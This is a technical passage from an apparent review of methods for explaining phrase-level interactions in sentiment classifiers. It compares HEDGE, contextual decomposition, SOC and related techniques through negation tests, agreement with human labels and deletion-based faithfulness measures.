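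Chen and colleagues used HEDGE to compare a BERT classifier, which was 92.4% accurate on SST, with an LSTM that was 84.2% accurate. Only BERT correctly classified a positive review containing "not a bad". BERT's tree has "not a bad" as a phrase from the first cut. In the LSTM's tree, "not" and "bad" do not combine, and "bad" pushes the prediction towards negative. Chen and colleagues found the same contrast for "never fails".

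These trees probably exaggerate the difference between the LSTM and BERT, because HEDGE tends to split negations that oppose the prediction. Suppose the LSTM scores "not" at −0.5, "bad" at −2.0 and "not bad" at −1.0. The interaction is +1.5, so the negation makes the phrase less negative without reversing its sentiment. But the LSTM predicts "negative", so HEDGE would separate the two words early and the tree would make them look unrelated. BERT predicts "positive", so HEDGE keeps the phrase whole. Some of the contrast between the trees therefore comes from the predictions. Scoring "not", "bad" and "not bad" directly in both classifiers avoids this problem and takes only a few runs.

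Not all LSTMs miss "never fails". In the LSTM that Murdoch and colleagues trained, the interaction vector for "never fails" was among the nearest neighbours of the one for "not bad".

HEDGE and ACD trees can explain the same classifier differently. An LSTM wrongly classified a negative review containing the phrase "bravura exercise in emptiness" as positive. HEDGE scored "bravura" as positive and "emptiness" as negative, and showed "bravura exercise" turning "in emptiness" positive. ACD gave the two words the wrong polarities and did not show the interaction. Chen and colleagues count this as a success for HEDGE.

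HEDGE's tree is the more sensible reading of the phrase, but the LSTM misclassified this review, so it may have misread individual words too. The two methods also measure different things, since HEDGE scores a word on its own while ACD scores its contribution to this sentence. An LSTM could treat "emptiness" as negative alone and still use it as positive evidence after "bravura exercise in". Replacing "emptiness" with a neutral noun would help settle the question. If the LSTM then scored the review as more positive, the word was counting against the prediction, as HEDGE's tree implies.

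### From the right sign to learned negation

Murdoch and colleagues conclude from their negation experiment that the LSTM "learns a negation mechanism". Their scores have the right signs, but several other mechanisms would produce the same signs.

A negative interaction between "not" and "good" can come from a memorised pattern. Suppose a classifier adds up word scores and subtracts 3.0 whenever "not" comes directly before "good". It scores "not good" at −0.5 + 2.0 − 3.0 = −1.5, with an interaction of −3.0, as in the table. But it scores "not particularly good" at about +1.5, because the rule no longer applies. The test phrases came from the training set, where such patterns are most likely to work.

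*UNMASK* (2026) describes the ten top features of an SST classifier as lists of words and phrases. Nine contain only single words, such as "worst", "cheap" and "lazy". The tenth counts towards the negative class and contains phrases such as "not enough", "not as", "too much" and "little more". "Not" and "enough" would show a negative interaction under this feature, even though "not" does not reverse the sentiment of "enough".

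Negation words also carry sentiment of their own. In Singh and colleagues' LSTM, the phrases that ACD scored as most negative included the single word "nowhere" and the fragment "conspicuously lacks." Subtracting the negation word's own score removes this effect from the interaction only to the extent that this score is accurate.

Human labels, not the classifier's output, determined which phrases counted as positive negations, so the result measures agreement with the labels. The criteria as stated also do not require the two labels to be opposite, so "not only funny" could qualify as a positive negation without negating anything. The result is presented as a histogram, without the number of phrases in each group or the share with the right sign, so readers cannot tell how often CD found no reversal.

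Some of the gap between positive and negative negations could come from the surrounding reviews. Phrases with negative labels occur mostly in negative reviews, and in CD the words outside a phrase can still affect its score through the output gate and the linearisation. The Yelp experiment is evidence against a large effect, because CD distinguished the opposing subphrases from their immediate context there. A direct check would use only negations whose review has the opposite sentiment.

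An interaction can have the right sign even when the negation fails. A classifier that scored "not good" at +1.0 would have an interaction of 1.0 + 0.5 − 2.0 = −0.5, which is correctly negative, but would still treat "not good" as praise. Large language models often make a similar error. *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested six open models on 648 pairs of prompts that differ only in a negation, such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". In 95% to 98% of the pairs, the negation moved the logits towards the right answer. Yet the models preferred the right answer in only 45% to 58% of the negated prompts, compared with over 91% of the prompts without negation.

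Attention in the later layers caused some of the errors on negated prompts by promoting words associated with the negated concept. Blocking this attention raised accuracy on those prompts to between 64% and 69%. These models had computed the negation and then partly overridden it, which an explanation tree would show only as a weak interaction.

An interaction score also doesn't show how a model negates. Zhou and colleagues distinguish suppression, where the model weakens the concept after "not", from construction, where it builds a new representation of the negated phrase. They found both in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, with construction more prominent. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) found that some components suppress the original answer and others promote a favourite alternative from the same category. Even so, the models they tested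 repeated the original answer under negation in 37% to 71% of cases. An interaction of −3.0 could come from suppression or construction. CD's interaction vectors contain more information, and the closeness of "not entertaining" to "not funny" would fit construction, though it is only an anecdote.

Both studies concern factual questions, where "not" alone gives no hint of the answer. A sentiment classifier has an easier task because it has only two answers to choose from and is trained directly on reversed phrases, so the studies' error rates may not apply to it.

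### Negation in recent sentiment classifiers

There is less direct evidence on sentiment. In *From TF-IDF to Transformers*, Shanto, Yadav and colleagues (2026) used IMDb film reviews to train seven classifiers, ranging from Naive Bayes to the transformer RoBERTa, which reached 93.0% accuracy. They report an error rate of 16.8% on reviews with complex negation and 7.9% on standard reviews. The classifiers often treated "not without its advantage" as negative. The researchers do not say how they sorted the reviews or which classifier the rates describe, so the figures show only that negation remained a source of errors.

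Their comparison of features is useful for the argument about memorisation. Adding two- and three-word sequences to single words raised the older classifiers' accuracy by about four percentage points, the same size as the gap between the LSTM and the bag-of-words model in Murdoch and colleagues' SST experiment. The datasets differ, but a gain of this size clearly does not require a general mechanism for combining words.

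Shanto and colleagues found that the classifiers gave more weight to the negative expressions in mixed reviews. This could be a learned bias or an effect of truncation. Their transformers read at most 128 tokens of a review, and *UNMASK* gives the average length of an IMDb review as 231 tokens, so a classifier would miss any verdict that came after the cut. An explanation tree could not reveal this, because it covers only the words that the classifier reads.

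Large language models can classify sentiment from a short instruction. Tichý, Marklová and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Linguistic Annotation*, evaluated 48 models on nine annotation tasks, including sentiment analysis, and found high agreement with the reference labels on several tasks. They caution that overall accuracy may hide poor results in an important category, and mixed reviews could be one. They also point out that disagreements over labels can reflect defensible readings as well as mistakes. For example, two readers could reasonably disagree about the overall sentiment of a review that called a film "charming, slow and forgettable", because no "but" indicates which adjective should prevail.

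Training a classifier on grammar may help it handle negation, since a parse shows which words a negation governs. Imran and Gómez-Rodríguez trained a transformer to use grammatical relations alongside sentiment, and it beat the same model trained without those relations on 10 of 11 datasets. The scores are for whole texts, so they do not show whether better handling of negation accounts for the gain.

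### A stronger test

A better experiment would use phrases that score differently under negation than under rules that only imitate it. The table compares three imaginary classifiers that all score "good" at 2.0, "bad" at −2.0 and "not good" at −1.5. The first adds up word scores, except for the pair "not good", whose score it has memorised. The second subtracts 3.5 from the score of any phrase after a negation word. The third multiplies the score of any such phrase by −0.75. For simplicity, "particularly" scores 0, "charm" scores 2.0, and "without" is a negation word like "not" and scores −0.5.

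| Phrase | Memorised pair | Fixed reduction | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| not good | −1.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| not particularly good | 1.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| not bad | −2.5 | −5.5 | 1.5 |
| not without charm | 1.0 | −5.0 | 1.1 |

A single phrase is not enough to test how a classifier handles negation. The memorised pair gets "not without charm" right by accident, because "charm" outweighs the two negation words. Only the third classifier gives all four phrases a sensible score. Its interactions are also larger when the negated phrase is stronger, a pattern that can be tested on other words.

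New negation words would test whether the classifier has learned more than the patterns around "not". Murdoch and colleagues' list omits "no", "without", "hardly" and prefixes, as in "unfunny". *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that language models' accuracy differed greatly depending on whether the same negation was written as a prefix or with "not". A sentiment test could pair "unfunny" with "not funny", and withhold some combinations of negation word and adjective from the training reviews. It should also include phrases such as "not only funny", since a classifier that reverses everything after "not" has learned the wrong rule.

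Double negation needs careful controls because it is rare. *Meaning Beyond Truth Conditions* (2025) tested whether language models prefer a doubly negated context to a singly negated one where the meaning requires it. Three of the models did poorly, and two versions of Llama 3.1 8B preferred the single negation. Adding "in fact" improved most models' results on this comparison but made all of them wrongly prefer a negated sentence to a plain affirmative one, possibly because the phrase often accompanies double negations and so led the models to predict one. A sentiment classifier could likewise score "not without its charms" correctly only because the phrase is familiar, so an unfamiliar phrase such as "never without tension" would be a better test.

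A test of longer scope would put more words between the negation and what it negates, as in "not good", "not a good film" and "not what anyone who saw it would call a good film". *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) offers a template. It tests whether language models can identify the words that a negation affects, in sentences whose word combinations did not occur in the prompt's examples, and compares the models with simple heuristics. For a sentiment classifier, the heuristics would include the n-gram regression, trained on the same reviews. Phrases that the regression also scores correctly would not count as evidence of learned negation. The remaining phrases would count only if both the phrase score and the sign of interaction were right, alone and inside reviews of either sentiment.

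## Agreement with human judgements of phrases

Plausibility is how well an explanation agrees with human judgement, whereas faithfulness is how well it agrees with what the model computes. For example, most readers would accept a score of +3.0 for "very good" and reject a score of −3.0. To measure the plausibility of phrase scores, some researchers compared them with SST's human phrase labels. Others compared them with the coefficients of a bag-of-words logistic regression, which are not human judgements but usually rank words in an order that readers find sensible. Others showed people explanations and asked them to guess the model's prediction, pick the better of two models or rank the explanations by how much they trusted them.

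### Word scores and regression coefficients

Murdoch and colleagues describe the coefficients of a sufficiently accurate logistic regression as the usual gold standard for interpretability. For each method, they calculated the Pearson correlation between these coefficients and the scores the method extracted from the LSTM, using every word in the validation data. The correlation is 1 if the scores and coefficients lie on a rising straight line and 0 if they have no linear relation.

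| Method | SST | Yelp |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.375 | 0.336 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.510 | 0.358 |
| Cell decomposition | 0.490 | 0.560 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.724 | 0.471 |
| CD | 0.758 | 0.520 |

On SST, CD was slightly ahead of integrated gradients and far ahead of the rest. On Yelp, cell decomposition came first. The SST regression and the LSTM started from the same pretrained word vectors, which may have raised all the SST correlations but probably doesn't explain the differences between methods.

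The regression gives "good" the same coefficient in every review, so this comparison favours methods whose word scores don't change with context. Leave-one-out gives "good" a score of −0.6 in "not very good", which is the true effect of removing the word, yet this score lowers the correlation. Jin and colleagues also calculated the correlation after averaging each word's scores over the whole SST test set, which gives an estimate of how much variation with context lowers it. On their LSTM, averaging raised the correlation from 0.65 to 0.72 for occlusion and from 0.62 to 0.70 for CD. The increase was only from 0.72 to 0.74 for SOC, which already averages over sampled contexts. Some of the apparent weakness of occlusion and CD therefore comes from variation with context, which is not necessarily an error.

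Their main results, without this averaging, cover three datasets. The third, TACRED, consists of sentences labelled with the relation between two entities, such as people or organisations. GradSHAP uses gradients to estimate Shapley values. The corpus average replaces SOC's language model with real sentences that contain the word or phrase.

| Method | SST, LSTM | SST, BERT | Yelp, LSTM | Yelp, BERT | TACRED, LSTM | TACRED, BERT |
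|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.65 | 0.22 | 0.69 | 0.38 | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| Direct Feed | 0.68 | 0.20 | 0.79 | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.20 |
| GradSHAP | 0.70 | 0.51 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.30 |
| CD | 0.62 | 0.23 | 0.75 | 0.26 | 0.65 | 0.01 |
| ACD | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| Corpus average | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| SCD | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
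| SOC | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.80 |

On the LSTMs, most methods score similarly, and the simple Direct Feed baseline even beats SCD and SOC on Yelp. The gaps are much larger on BERT, where CD falls to between 0.01 and 0.26 while SCD and SOC stay at 0.55 or above. The corpus average does very well for single words because they occur often enough to average over.

On SST, CD beats leave-one-out by 0.25 in correlation in Murdoch and colleagues' results, but here occlusion is slightly ahead of CD. One LSTM classified 87.2% of reviews correctly and the other about 82%. The two versions of occlusion also replace words differently, and the earlier one measured changes in log probability instead of unnormalised scores. Any of these differences could be responsible, so a correlation from one paper is a poor guide to a correlation from another.

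ACD's low scores on the LSTMs are also surprising, because Singh and colleagues found that their new rules hardly changed the explanations of their SST model. They stated the rule β_out = ReLU(β) for ReLU layers, but Jin and colleagues describe it as a rule for activation functions in general. If Jin and colleagues applied it to the sigmoid gates of an LSTM, a phrase that contributed nothing to a gate would still get σ(0) = 0.5. This could explain some of the poor results, but their paper does not give enough detail to confirm this.

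### Phrase scores and the treebank's labels

Murdoch and colleagues used SST's labels to test phrase scores directly. They looked for reviews containing a phrase that had the opposite label and was one third to two thirds as long as the review. If a method works, the positive phrases in negative reviews should score higher than the negative phrases in positive reviews.

They measured the separation with a one-sided Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic. This is the largest amount, over all thresholds, by which the share of negative phrases scoring below a threshold exceeds the share of positive phrases scoring below it. For example, the statistic would be 0.74 if 85% of the negative phrases and 11% of the positive ones scored below the threshold that separated them best. CD reached 0.74, gradients 0.61, leave-one-out 0.58, integrated gradients 0.33 and cell decomposition 0.

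CD's lead is clear, but the statistic doesn't require the scores to have the right sign. Integrated gradients gave negative scores to 87% of the positive phrases, and got 0.33 only because the negative phrases tended to score even lower. Cell decomposition, which had done best on Yelp words, scored the negative phrases higher than the positive ones, as one would expect if its word scores absorb the sentiment of the surrounding review. Gradients and leave-one-out had done badly on words but came second and third on phrases, so results on single words are a poor guide to how a method handles phrases.

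The search compared phrases with the review's label, not with the LSTM's prediction. When the LSTM misclassifies a review, a phrase that opposes the label agrees with the prediction, so a method that spreads the prediction over all the words would score that phrase correctly. The LSTM misclassifies a minority of reviews, but mixed reviews are the most likely to be misclassified.

Jin and colleagues calculated the correlation between the SST labels and the scores of all the phrases in the parse trees. They did not train their classifiers on the phrase labels, so the classifiers could not have memorised those labels.

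| Method | LSTM | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.49 | 0.41 |
| Direct Feed | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| GradSHAP | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| CD | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| ACD | 0.19 | 0.37 |
| Corpus average | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| SCD | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| SOC | 0.56 | 0.66 |

SOC is the best method for BERT by a clear margin, and on the LSTM it is level with Direct Feed. The result for GradSHAP is more awkward. It is an additive attribution, yet it matches SCD on BERT and is well ahead of CD and ACD. A phrase correlation therefore rewards interactions much less than one might think. The example sentence shows why, using invented human labels from −2 to 2:

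| Phrase | Human label | Classifier's score for the phrase alone | Sum of Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| not | −1 | −0.5 | −2.17 |
| very | 0 | 0.1 | 0.38 |
| good | 1 | 2.0 | 0.78 |
| very good | 2 | 3.0 | 1.17 |
| not very good | −1 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Correlation with the labels | | 0.99 | 0.89 |

The Shapley values don't show the negation at all, yet their correlation is still 0.89. A stricter test would compare interactions. Subtracting the labels of the parts from the label of the whole gives +1 for "very good" and −2 for the negation. The classifier's interactions, +0.9 and −3.5, have the same signs, while the additive scores give zero for both. Murdoch and colleagues' negation experiment is closer to this test than any phrase correlation, but it only compared the direction of each interaction with the phrase's label.

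*How does this interaction affect me?* (2020) uses the same two correlations to evaluate another interaction method, but only on each method's highest and lowest 10% of scores. It also leaves out the label of the whole text. These results can't be compared with the ones in the table either, because dropping the many phrases with middling scores usually raises a correlation, and each method is judged on a different set of phrases.

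### Picking the better of two models

To test whether explanations help people judge a classifier, Singh and colleagues recruited eleven graduate students from their own institution, all of whom had taken a machine-learning class. The students compared an accurate model with a damaged copy in which the researchers had randomly shuffled some of the weights. For SST, shuffling 25% of the weights reduced the LSTM's accuracy from 85.8% to 79.8%. Each question showed explanations of two predictions, one that only the accurate model got right and one that only the damaged copy got right, so students couldn't just choose the model with the correct answer.

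On SST, only students shown ACD or CD picked the better model more often than chance. ACD was significantly better than integrated gradients and occlusion, but not CD. Because ACD adds a tree to CD scores, the study doesn't show that the tree itself helped students choose between the two sentiment classifiers. On ImageNet photographs, only ACD beat chance, and its advantage over the other methods was not significant (p-values between 0.07 and 0.15). On handwritten digits, the methods did about equally well.

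The study was also small. Eleven students each answered three questions per method and dataset, for 33 answers in each case. Even if the answers were independent, the standard error of a success rate near 50% would be about nine percentage points, so the experiment could detect only large differences.

The students then ranked the four methods by how much each explanation made them trust the model, using three correct predictions of the accurate model per dataset. ACD ranked significantly higher than every other method on SST and ImageNet (p below 0.005), with an average of 3.5 out of 4 on ImageNet. On the digits, it was significantly ahead only of occlusion. (The survey asked students to give the best explanation a 1, while the published figure counts higher ranks as better.)

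Choosing a model is a more informative task than the trust ranking. An explanation of the damaged classifier should contain scores that look wrong to a reader, so a method that always produced sensible-looking scores would make the two models indistinguishable. The same method could do very well in the trust ranking, where the students saw only correct predictions and could not check whether an explanation described the model.

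Jin and colleagues used only the trust ranking. For BERT on SST, people ranked four explanations drawn on the same parse trees, and they placed SOC significantly above ACD (p < 0.05) and GradSHAP (p < 0.001). For the LSTM on TACRED, ACD's merging procedure built the trees, and people ranked SCD significantly above CD and Direct Feed (p < 10⁻⁶). The paper doesn't give the number of participants. GradSHAP ranked significantly below SOC even though its phrase correlation was only 0.06 lower, perhaps because people notice a missing reversal that barely affects the correlation.

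In the first version of their paper on CD-T, published in July 2024, Hsu and colleagues repeated both tasks for BERT and extracted the highest-scoring SST phrases, such as "a deep and meaningful film" and "the movie fails". Eleven graduate students with machine-learning research backgrounds compared CD-T with LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients on SST and AGNews, a news-topic dataset. The damaged models were much worse than in the earlier study, with accuracy falling from 92.4% to 60.9% on SST and from 95.1% to 66.7% on AGNews. Even so, students using LIME or SHAP performed at about chance. CD-T did better than both and was roughly level with integrated gradients on SST, but integrated gradients did better on AGNews. In the trust ranking, where 1 was best and random ranking would average 2.5, CD-T averaged 2.1.

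Integrated gradients scores only single words, so this study again provides no evidence that phrase scores helped. The results for integrated gradients also differ between the two studies, as it was no better than chance for the LSTM in 2018. Hsu and colleagues' damaged models were much weaker and may have been easier to spot.

### Guessing the prediction from one phrase

Chen and colleagues tested HEDGE on 100 randomly chosen IMDb film reviews with nine Amazon Mechanical Turk workers. The workers saw each review with the word or phrase that each method ranked most important. From that word or phrase, they guessed whether the LSTM had predicted "positive" or "negative", or answered that they couldn't tell. The coherence score is the share of guesses that matched the LSTM's prediction.

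| Method | Coherence |
|---|---|
| HEDGE | 0.89 |
| LIME | 0.85 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.82 |
| Sampled Shapley values | 0.78 |
| L-Shapley | 0.75 |
| C-Shapley | 0.73 |
| ACD | 0.68 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.56 |

L-Shapley and C-Shapley approximate Shapley values with less computation by considering only nearby words, and KernelSHAP estimates them with a regression. HEDGE's lead over ACD is large, but its lead over LIME is only about four reviews in a hundred, and Chen and colleagues report no significance test. LIME chooses a single word, and for a long review one word such as "awful" is often enough to guess the prediction, so phrases have little chance to help in this task.

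Chen and colleagues showed workers the review and only the most important group from each HEDGE or ACD tree, limited to five words because these groups can be very long, so the workers did not judge the trees themselves. The LSTM was 87% accurate, so a worker who ignored the phrases and understood every review correctly would have matched its predictions about 87% of the time. The low scores of some methods show that workers did pay attention to the phrases, but 0.89 is hardly better than a worker could score from the review alone. The reviews that the LSTM misclassified, perhaps 13 of the 100, would be the most informative, because there a worker has to guess a prediction that contradicts the text, but Chen and colleagues do not report results for them separately.

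They also ran HEDGE on three models. Coherence was 0.89 for the LSTM, 0.84 for a convolutional network and 0.75 for BERT, the most accurate of the three. Chen and colleagues suggest a possible trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. Three models are not much evidence for a trade-off, and the method may be at fault. HEDGE's importance score resembles Direct Feed, which did much worse on BERT than on the LSTM. Repeating the test with SOC phrases from the same BERT model would help to separate the two explanations. (The paper gives BERT's IMDb accuracy as 97% beside the coherence scores and as 93% elsewhere.)

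Newer data on human agreement mostly cover rationales, the parts of a text that people consider decisive, rather than scored phrases. *LIME-LLM* (2026) replaces LIME's word deletion with fluent variants of the text written by a language model. It measures agreement by the area under the ROC curve, the probability that a word people marked ranks above one they didn't, so 0.5 is chance. LIME scored 0.510 on SST and 0.336 on HateXplain, SHAP's partition explainer scored 0.529 and 0.521, and LIME-LLM scored 0.681 and 0.627.

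The partition explainer, the only one of the three that scores nested groups of words, ranked words barely better than chance on SST. But it scored highest there on another measure, which gives more weight to precision among the top-ranked words, with 0.455 against 0.425 for the new method. Neither measure captures interactions between words, because a rationale marks "not" and "good" the same way whether or not one reverses the other.

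### When high agreement misleads

A NeurIPS 2020 reviewer objected to the use of SST labels to evaluate the method in *How does this interaction affect me?*. A model may reach its prediction for different reasons than a human would, so a low score doesn't always mean that the explanation method is unfaithful. The reviewer also saw no reason to treat a linear model's coefficients as a reference for attribution scores.

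A method can also agree with human labels without being faithful to the classifier, and this problem is at least as serious. A method that ignored the classifier and looked up each phrase in SST would have a correlation of 1.0 with the labels for every classifier, including one with random weights. The imaginary classifier that has memorised "not good" and otherwise adds up word scores gives "not bad" a score of −2.5. A faithful method would report −2.5, and readers would reject it. A method that reported +0.5 would look better but hide the classifier's mistake. In a real case, the hate-speech study by Kennedy and colleagues, SOC showed that BERT treated "muslim" as evidence of hate. SOC was useful there because it produced a score that people found unacceptable.

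Jin and colleagues' LSTM with inverted labels for isolated words also shows the problem. Direct Feed's phrase correlation fell to 0.09, while SCD and SOC stayed above 0.55. Yet Direct Feed's scores accurately reflected what this LSTM does with an isolated word. SCD and SOC describe what the word does inside a sentence, which is usually what a reader wants to know. This is the reason to prefer them, rather than their closer agreement with human judgements.

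The correlations limit how faithful a method can be, but only loosely. Suppose the model's true phrase scores, under whatever definition one has chosen, have a correlation of a with the labels, and a method's scores have a correlation of b with the same labels. The correlation between the method and the model must then lie within

ab ± √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)).

If a is 0.8, SOC's result of 0.66 on BERT means that its correlation with the model could be anywhere from 0.08 to 0.98. For CD, with a result of 0.31, the range is −0.32 to 0.82. High agreement with people therefore barely limits how well or badly a method may describe the model, but low agreement rules out a near-perfect description if the model itself agrees well with people. The same reasoning applies to signs. If the classifier reads 90% of clearly positive or negative phrases as people do, a method that agrees with people on 60%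 must misreport the classifier on at least 30%, and one that agrees on 98% must misreport it on at least 8%.

Agreement is useful evidence when the model is known to be accurate and the phrases belong to the kind of text it was trained on, because the model then probably interprets most of them as people do. The human labels must also measure the same thing as the explanation score, and SST's labels describe phrases apart from their sentences. BERT on SST nearly meets these conditions, with 92% accuracy on whole reviews. CD's phrase correlation there rises only from 0.31 to 0.38 after averaging over contexts, so its dependence on context explains little of the gap with SOC. The most likely explanation is that CD's rules for LSTMs describe BERT poorly.

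The evidence from TACRED is weaker. The LSTM reached an F1 of 0.64 and BERT 0.68, where 1 is perfect, and Jin and colleagues do not give the accuracy of the reference linear model. A method could disagree with that model because the method is wrong, because the network relies on different words, or because a sum of word weights is a bad model of relations between entities. Phrases outside the training domain pose a similar problem, even for an accurate classifier. If a classifier trained on film reviews scores "unpredictable" as praise in a review of a car's steering, a method that reports this score will disagree with drivers, but it has correctly identified the classifier's error.

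## Faithfulness to the model

An explanation is faithful if it describes what the classifier computes, including its mistakes. Nobody knows the correct phrase scores of a real network, so researchers test faithfulness indirectly. They change the text, usually by deleting part of it, then run the classifier again and check whether the output changes as the explanation implies. If an explanation gives a word a high score for the predicted class, removing the word should make that class less probable.

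### Deletion tests

Chen and colleagues used two deletion measures to evaluate HEDGE. For both, they ranked each text's words by score and removed the top 20%. The area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) is the average loss of probability:

AOPC(k) = (1/N) × the sum over the N texts of [p(ŷ | x) − p(ŷ | x without its top k% of words)].

Here ŷ is the class that the classifier predicted for the text x. Higher is better. The name comes from a version that averages over a series of growing deletions, but Chen and colleagues use one value of k at a time. Their other measure, log-odds, replaces the top r% of the words with padding:

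log-odds(r) = (1/N) × the sum over the N texts of ln [p(ŷ | x with its top r% padded) / p(ŷ | x)].

Lower is better. Despite its name, it compares probabilities, not odds.

With the invented scores for "not very good", the classifier gives "negative" a probability of 73%. If an explanation ranks "not" first, "not" is deleted and the probability falls to 5%. The sentence contributes 0.68 to AOPC and ln(0.047/0.731) = −2.7 to log-odds. If an explanation ranks "good" first, the probability falls only to 60%, and the contributions are 0.13 and −0.20. Log-odds has no lower limit, so a few texts with a probability near zero can dominate the average, whereas no text can contribute more than 1 to AOPC.

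The table gives the AOPC results for k = 20. The IMDB figures come from 2,000 randomly chosen reviews.

| Method | SST, LSTM | SST, CNN | SST, BERT | IMDB, LSTM | IMDB, CNN | IMDB, BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.441 | 0.434 | 0.464 | 0.630 | 0.598 | 0.335 |
| CD | 0.384 | – | – | 0.495 | – | – |
| LIME | 0.444 | 0.473 | 0.134 | 0.764 | 0.691 | 0.060 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.360 | 0.387 | 0.411 | 0.542 | 0.464 | 0.223 |
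| Sampled Shapley values | 0.450 | 0.487 | 0.462 | 0.757 | 0.707 | 0.355 |
| HEDGE | 0.458 | 0.494 | 0.479 | 0.783 | 0.719 | 0.411 |

HEDGE came first in every column and had the best log-odds throughout (for BERT on SST, −0.862 against −0.723 for leave-one-out). Its lead over sampled Shapley values ranges from 0.007 to 0.056, and Chen and colleagues give no error margins. HEDGE's score on IMDB is much lower for BERT than for the LSTM. This doesn't necessarily mean that HEDGE explains BERT worse, since BERT may still have enough evidence to keep its prediction after losing a fifth of a long review.

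The comparison has no random baseline, although deleting any words damages the text, which accounts for some of the drop. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) includes one, comparing word deletions in order of occlusion score with deletions in random order for 1,000 utterances. The probability fell faster in occlusion order in all four configurations tested, so the scores carry information on average. They were not reliably better for confident decisions. The correlation between a decision's probability and the area under its deletion curve, where a smaller area is better, ranged from −0.38 to +0.25. A good average therefore doesn't guarantee a faithful explanation of any one review, even when the classifier is confident.

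### Any tree has the same bottom row

Chen and colleagues used word scores for their AOPC and log-odds comparisons, so they took HEDGE's scores from the bottom level of its trees. HEDGE scores a word by giving the classifier that word alone, with padding everywhere else, so where it cuts the text doesn't affect the score. If HEDGE cut every review at random, its AOPC for BERT on SST would still be 0.479. The whole table therefore measures how well a word's score in isolation predicts the effect of deleting it, and contains no information about which words belong together.

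The example sentence shows how this can produce a high score. For the negative class, HEDGE ranks the words "not", "very", "good", and leave-one-out ranks them "not", "good", "very". If the test deletes the top two words, HEDGE's order leaves "good", which the classifier gives a 12% probability of being negative, and leave-one-out's order leaves "very", at 48%. HEDGE scores 0.61 and leave-one-out 0.26, but both trees of adjacent groups, [not [very good]] and [[not very] good], would also have scored 0.61.

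Deletion tests also favour some methods because of how those methods work. If the test deletes a single word and replaces it in the same way as leave-one-out, no method can beat leave-one-out, since it picks the word whose deletion has the largest effect. Chen and colleagues found that leave-one-out did better than HEDGE when k and r were small, and they suspect this is because its criterion matches the measures. Ju and colleagues warn that AOPC tends to favour methods based on erasing words.

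*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) estimates importance with a Sobol method that uses random masks, which by default remove about half of the words at once. On IMDB, these masks often removed words critical to the decision, and the method matched occlusion only when the masks removed far fewer words. A method's rank in a deletion test thus depends partly on how closely its own deletions resemble the test's.

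### Shuffling the top phrase

Chen and colleagues introduced a third measure, the cohesion score, for phrases. They take the span with the highest importance score out of the text and put its words back one at a time, each at a random position. The cohesion score is the average loss of probability over Q = 100 shuffled versions of each text:

cohesion = (1/N) × the sum over the texts of (1/Q) × the sum over the versions of [p(ŷ | x) − p(ŷ | shuffled version)].

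In "a waste of good performance", HEDGE's top span is "waste of good". One shuffled version might read "good a performance of waste". If the classifier gave "negative" a probability of 0.90 for the original and 0.85 on average for the shuffled versions, the cohesion score would be 0.05. Shuffling keeps every word, so a bag-of-words classifier would always get zero. Unlike a deletion test, the score is therefore sensitive to how words combine.

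For the LSTM, HEDGE scored 0.020 on SST and 0.050 on IMDB, while ACD scored 0.015 and 0.038. These differences are about one percentage point of probability or less. HEDGE's spans scored far higher for BERT, at 0.124 and 0.103, than for the convolutional network, at 0.016 and 0.012. Chen and colleagues conclude that BERT relies more on context.

However, shuffling a phrase also breaks the sentence's grammar, and a classifier sensitive to word order may lose confidence whichever words move. The displaced words also land inside other phrases. In a positive review that contains "not a bad" and "a great cast", a shuffle can put "not" in front of "great" and create a new negation. Longer spans cause more disruption, so a method that picks longer spans has an advantage. Chen and colleagues mention no limit on span length here, unlike in their human study.

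Shuffling a randomly chosen span of the same length would show how much of the loss comes from the disruption alone, but they report no such control. Even with that control, the score would cover only one node of each tree.

### Deleting whole groups

Ju and colleagues let the tree affect a deletion test by collecting the groups from all levels of HE's tree and sorting them by score. Starting from the top, they add each group to the deletion list if it fits within the number of words left to delete, and skip it otherwise. A tree with useful groups can then select different words than a ranking of single words would.

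The next table compares three papers' results for BERT on short film reviews, with 20% of the words deleted. SST took its reviews from the Rotten Tomatoes collection. Chen, Li and colleagues proposed Poincaré Explanation (PE).

| Method | Chen and colleagues, SST | Ju and colleagues, SST | Chen, Li and colleagues, Rotten Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.464 | 0.420 | – |
| LIME | 0.134 | 0.558 | – |
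| L-Shapley | 0.435 | 0.456 | – |
| ACD | – | 0.390 | – |
| SOC | – | – | 0.117 |
| HEDGE | 0.479 | 0.441 | 0.134 |
| HE with leave-one-out | – | 0.563 | 0.117 |
| HE with LIME | – | 0.619 | 0.195 |
| PE | – | – | 0.352 |

In Ju and colleagues' results, HE improved on its starting word scores by 0.14 for leave-one-out and 0.06 for LIME. On MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs for natural language inference, it gained about 0.09 in both cases. LIME's scores are not comparable between levels of the tree, so Ju and colleagues evaluated each level separately and kept the best result. To compensate, they gave plain LIME the best of ten runs. The LIME comparison still needs some caution, because those runs differ only in their random samples while the levels contain different groups, which probably gave HE more chances of a high score.

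Grouping phrases can also raise the score on this test when the phrases don't interact in the classifier's logits. In the earlier example, two phrases each add 3.0 to the positive logit difference. Each has a leave-one-out score of only 0.045, because the other keeps the probability high, but the pair scores 0.498. HE would merge the two phrases and delete them early, which raises its AOPC, although the classifier only adds their contributions. HE would not gain this advantage from finding redundant words if the group-deletion test measured the loss in logits.

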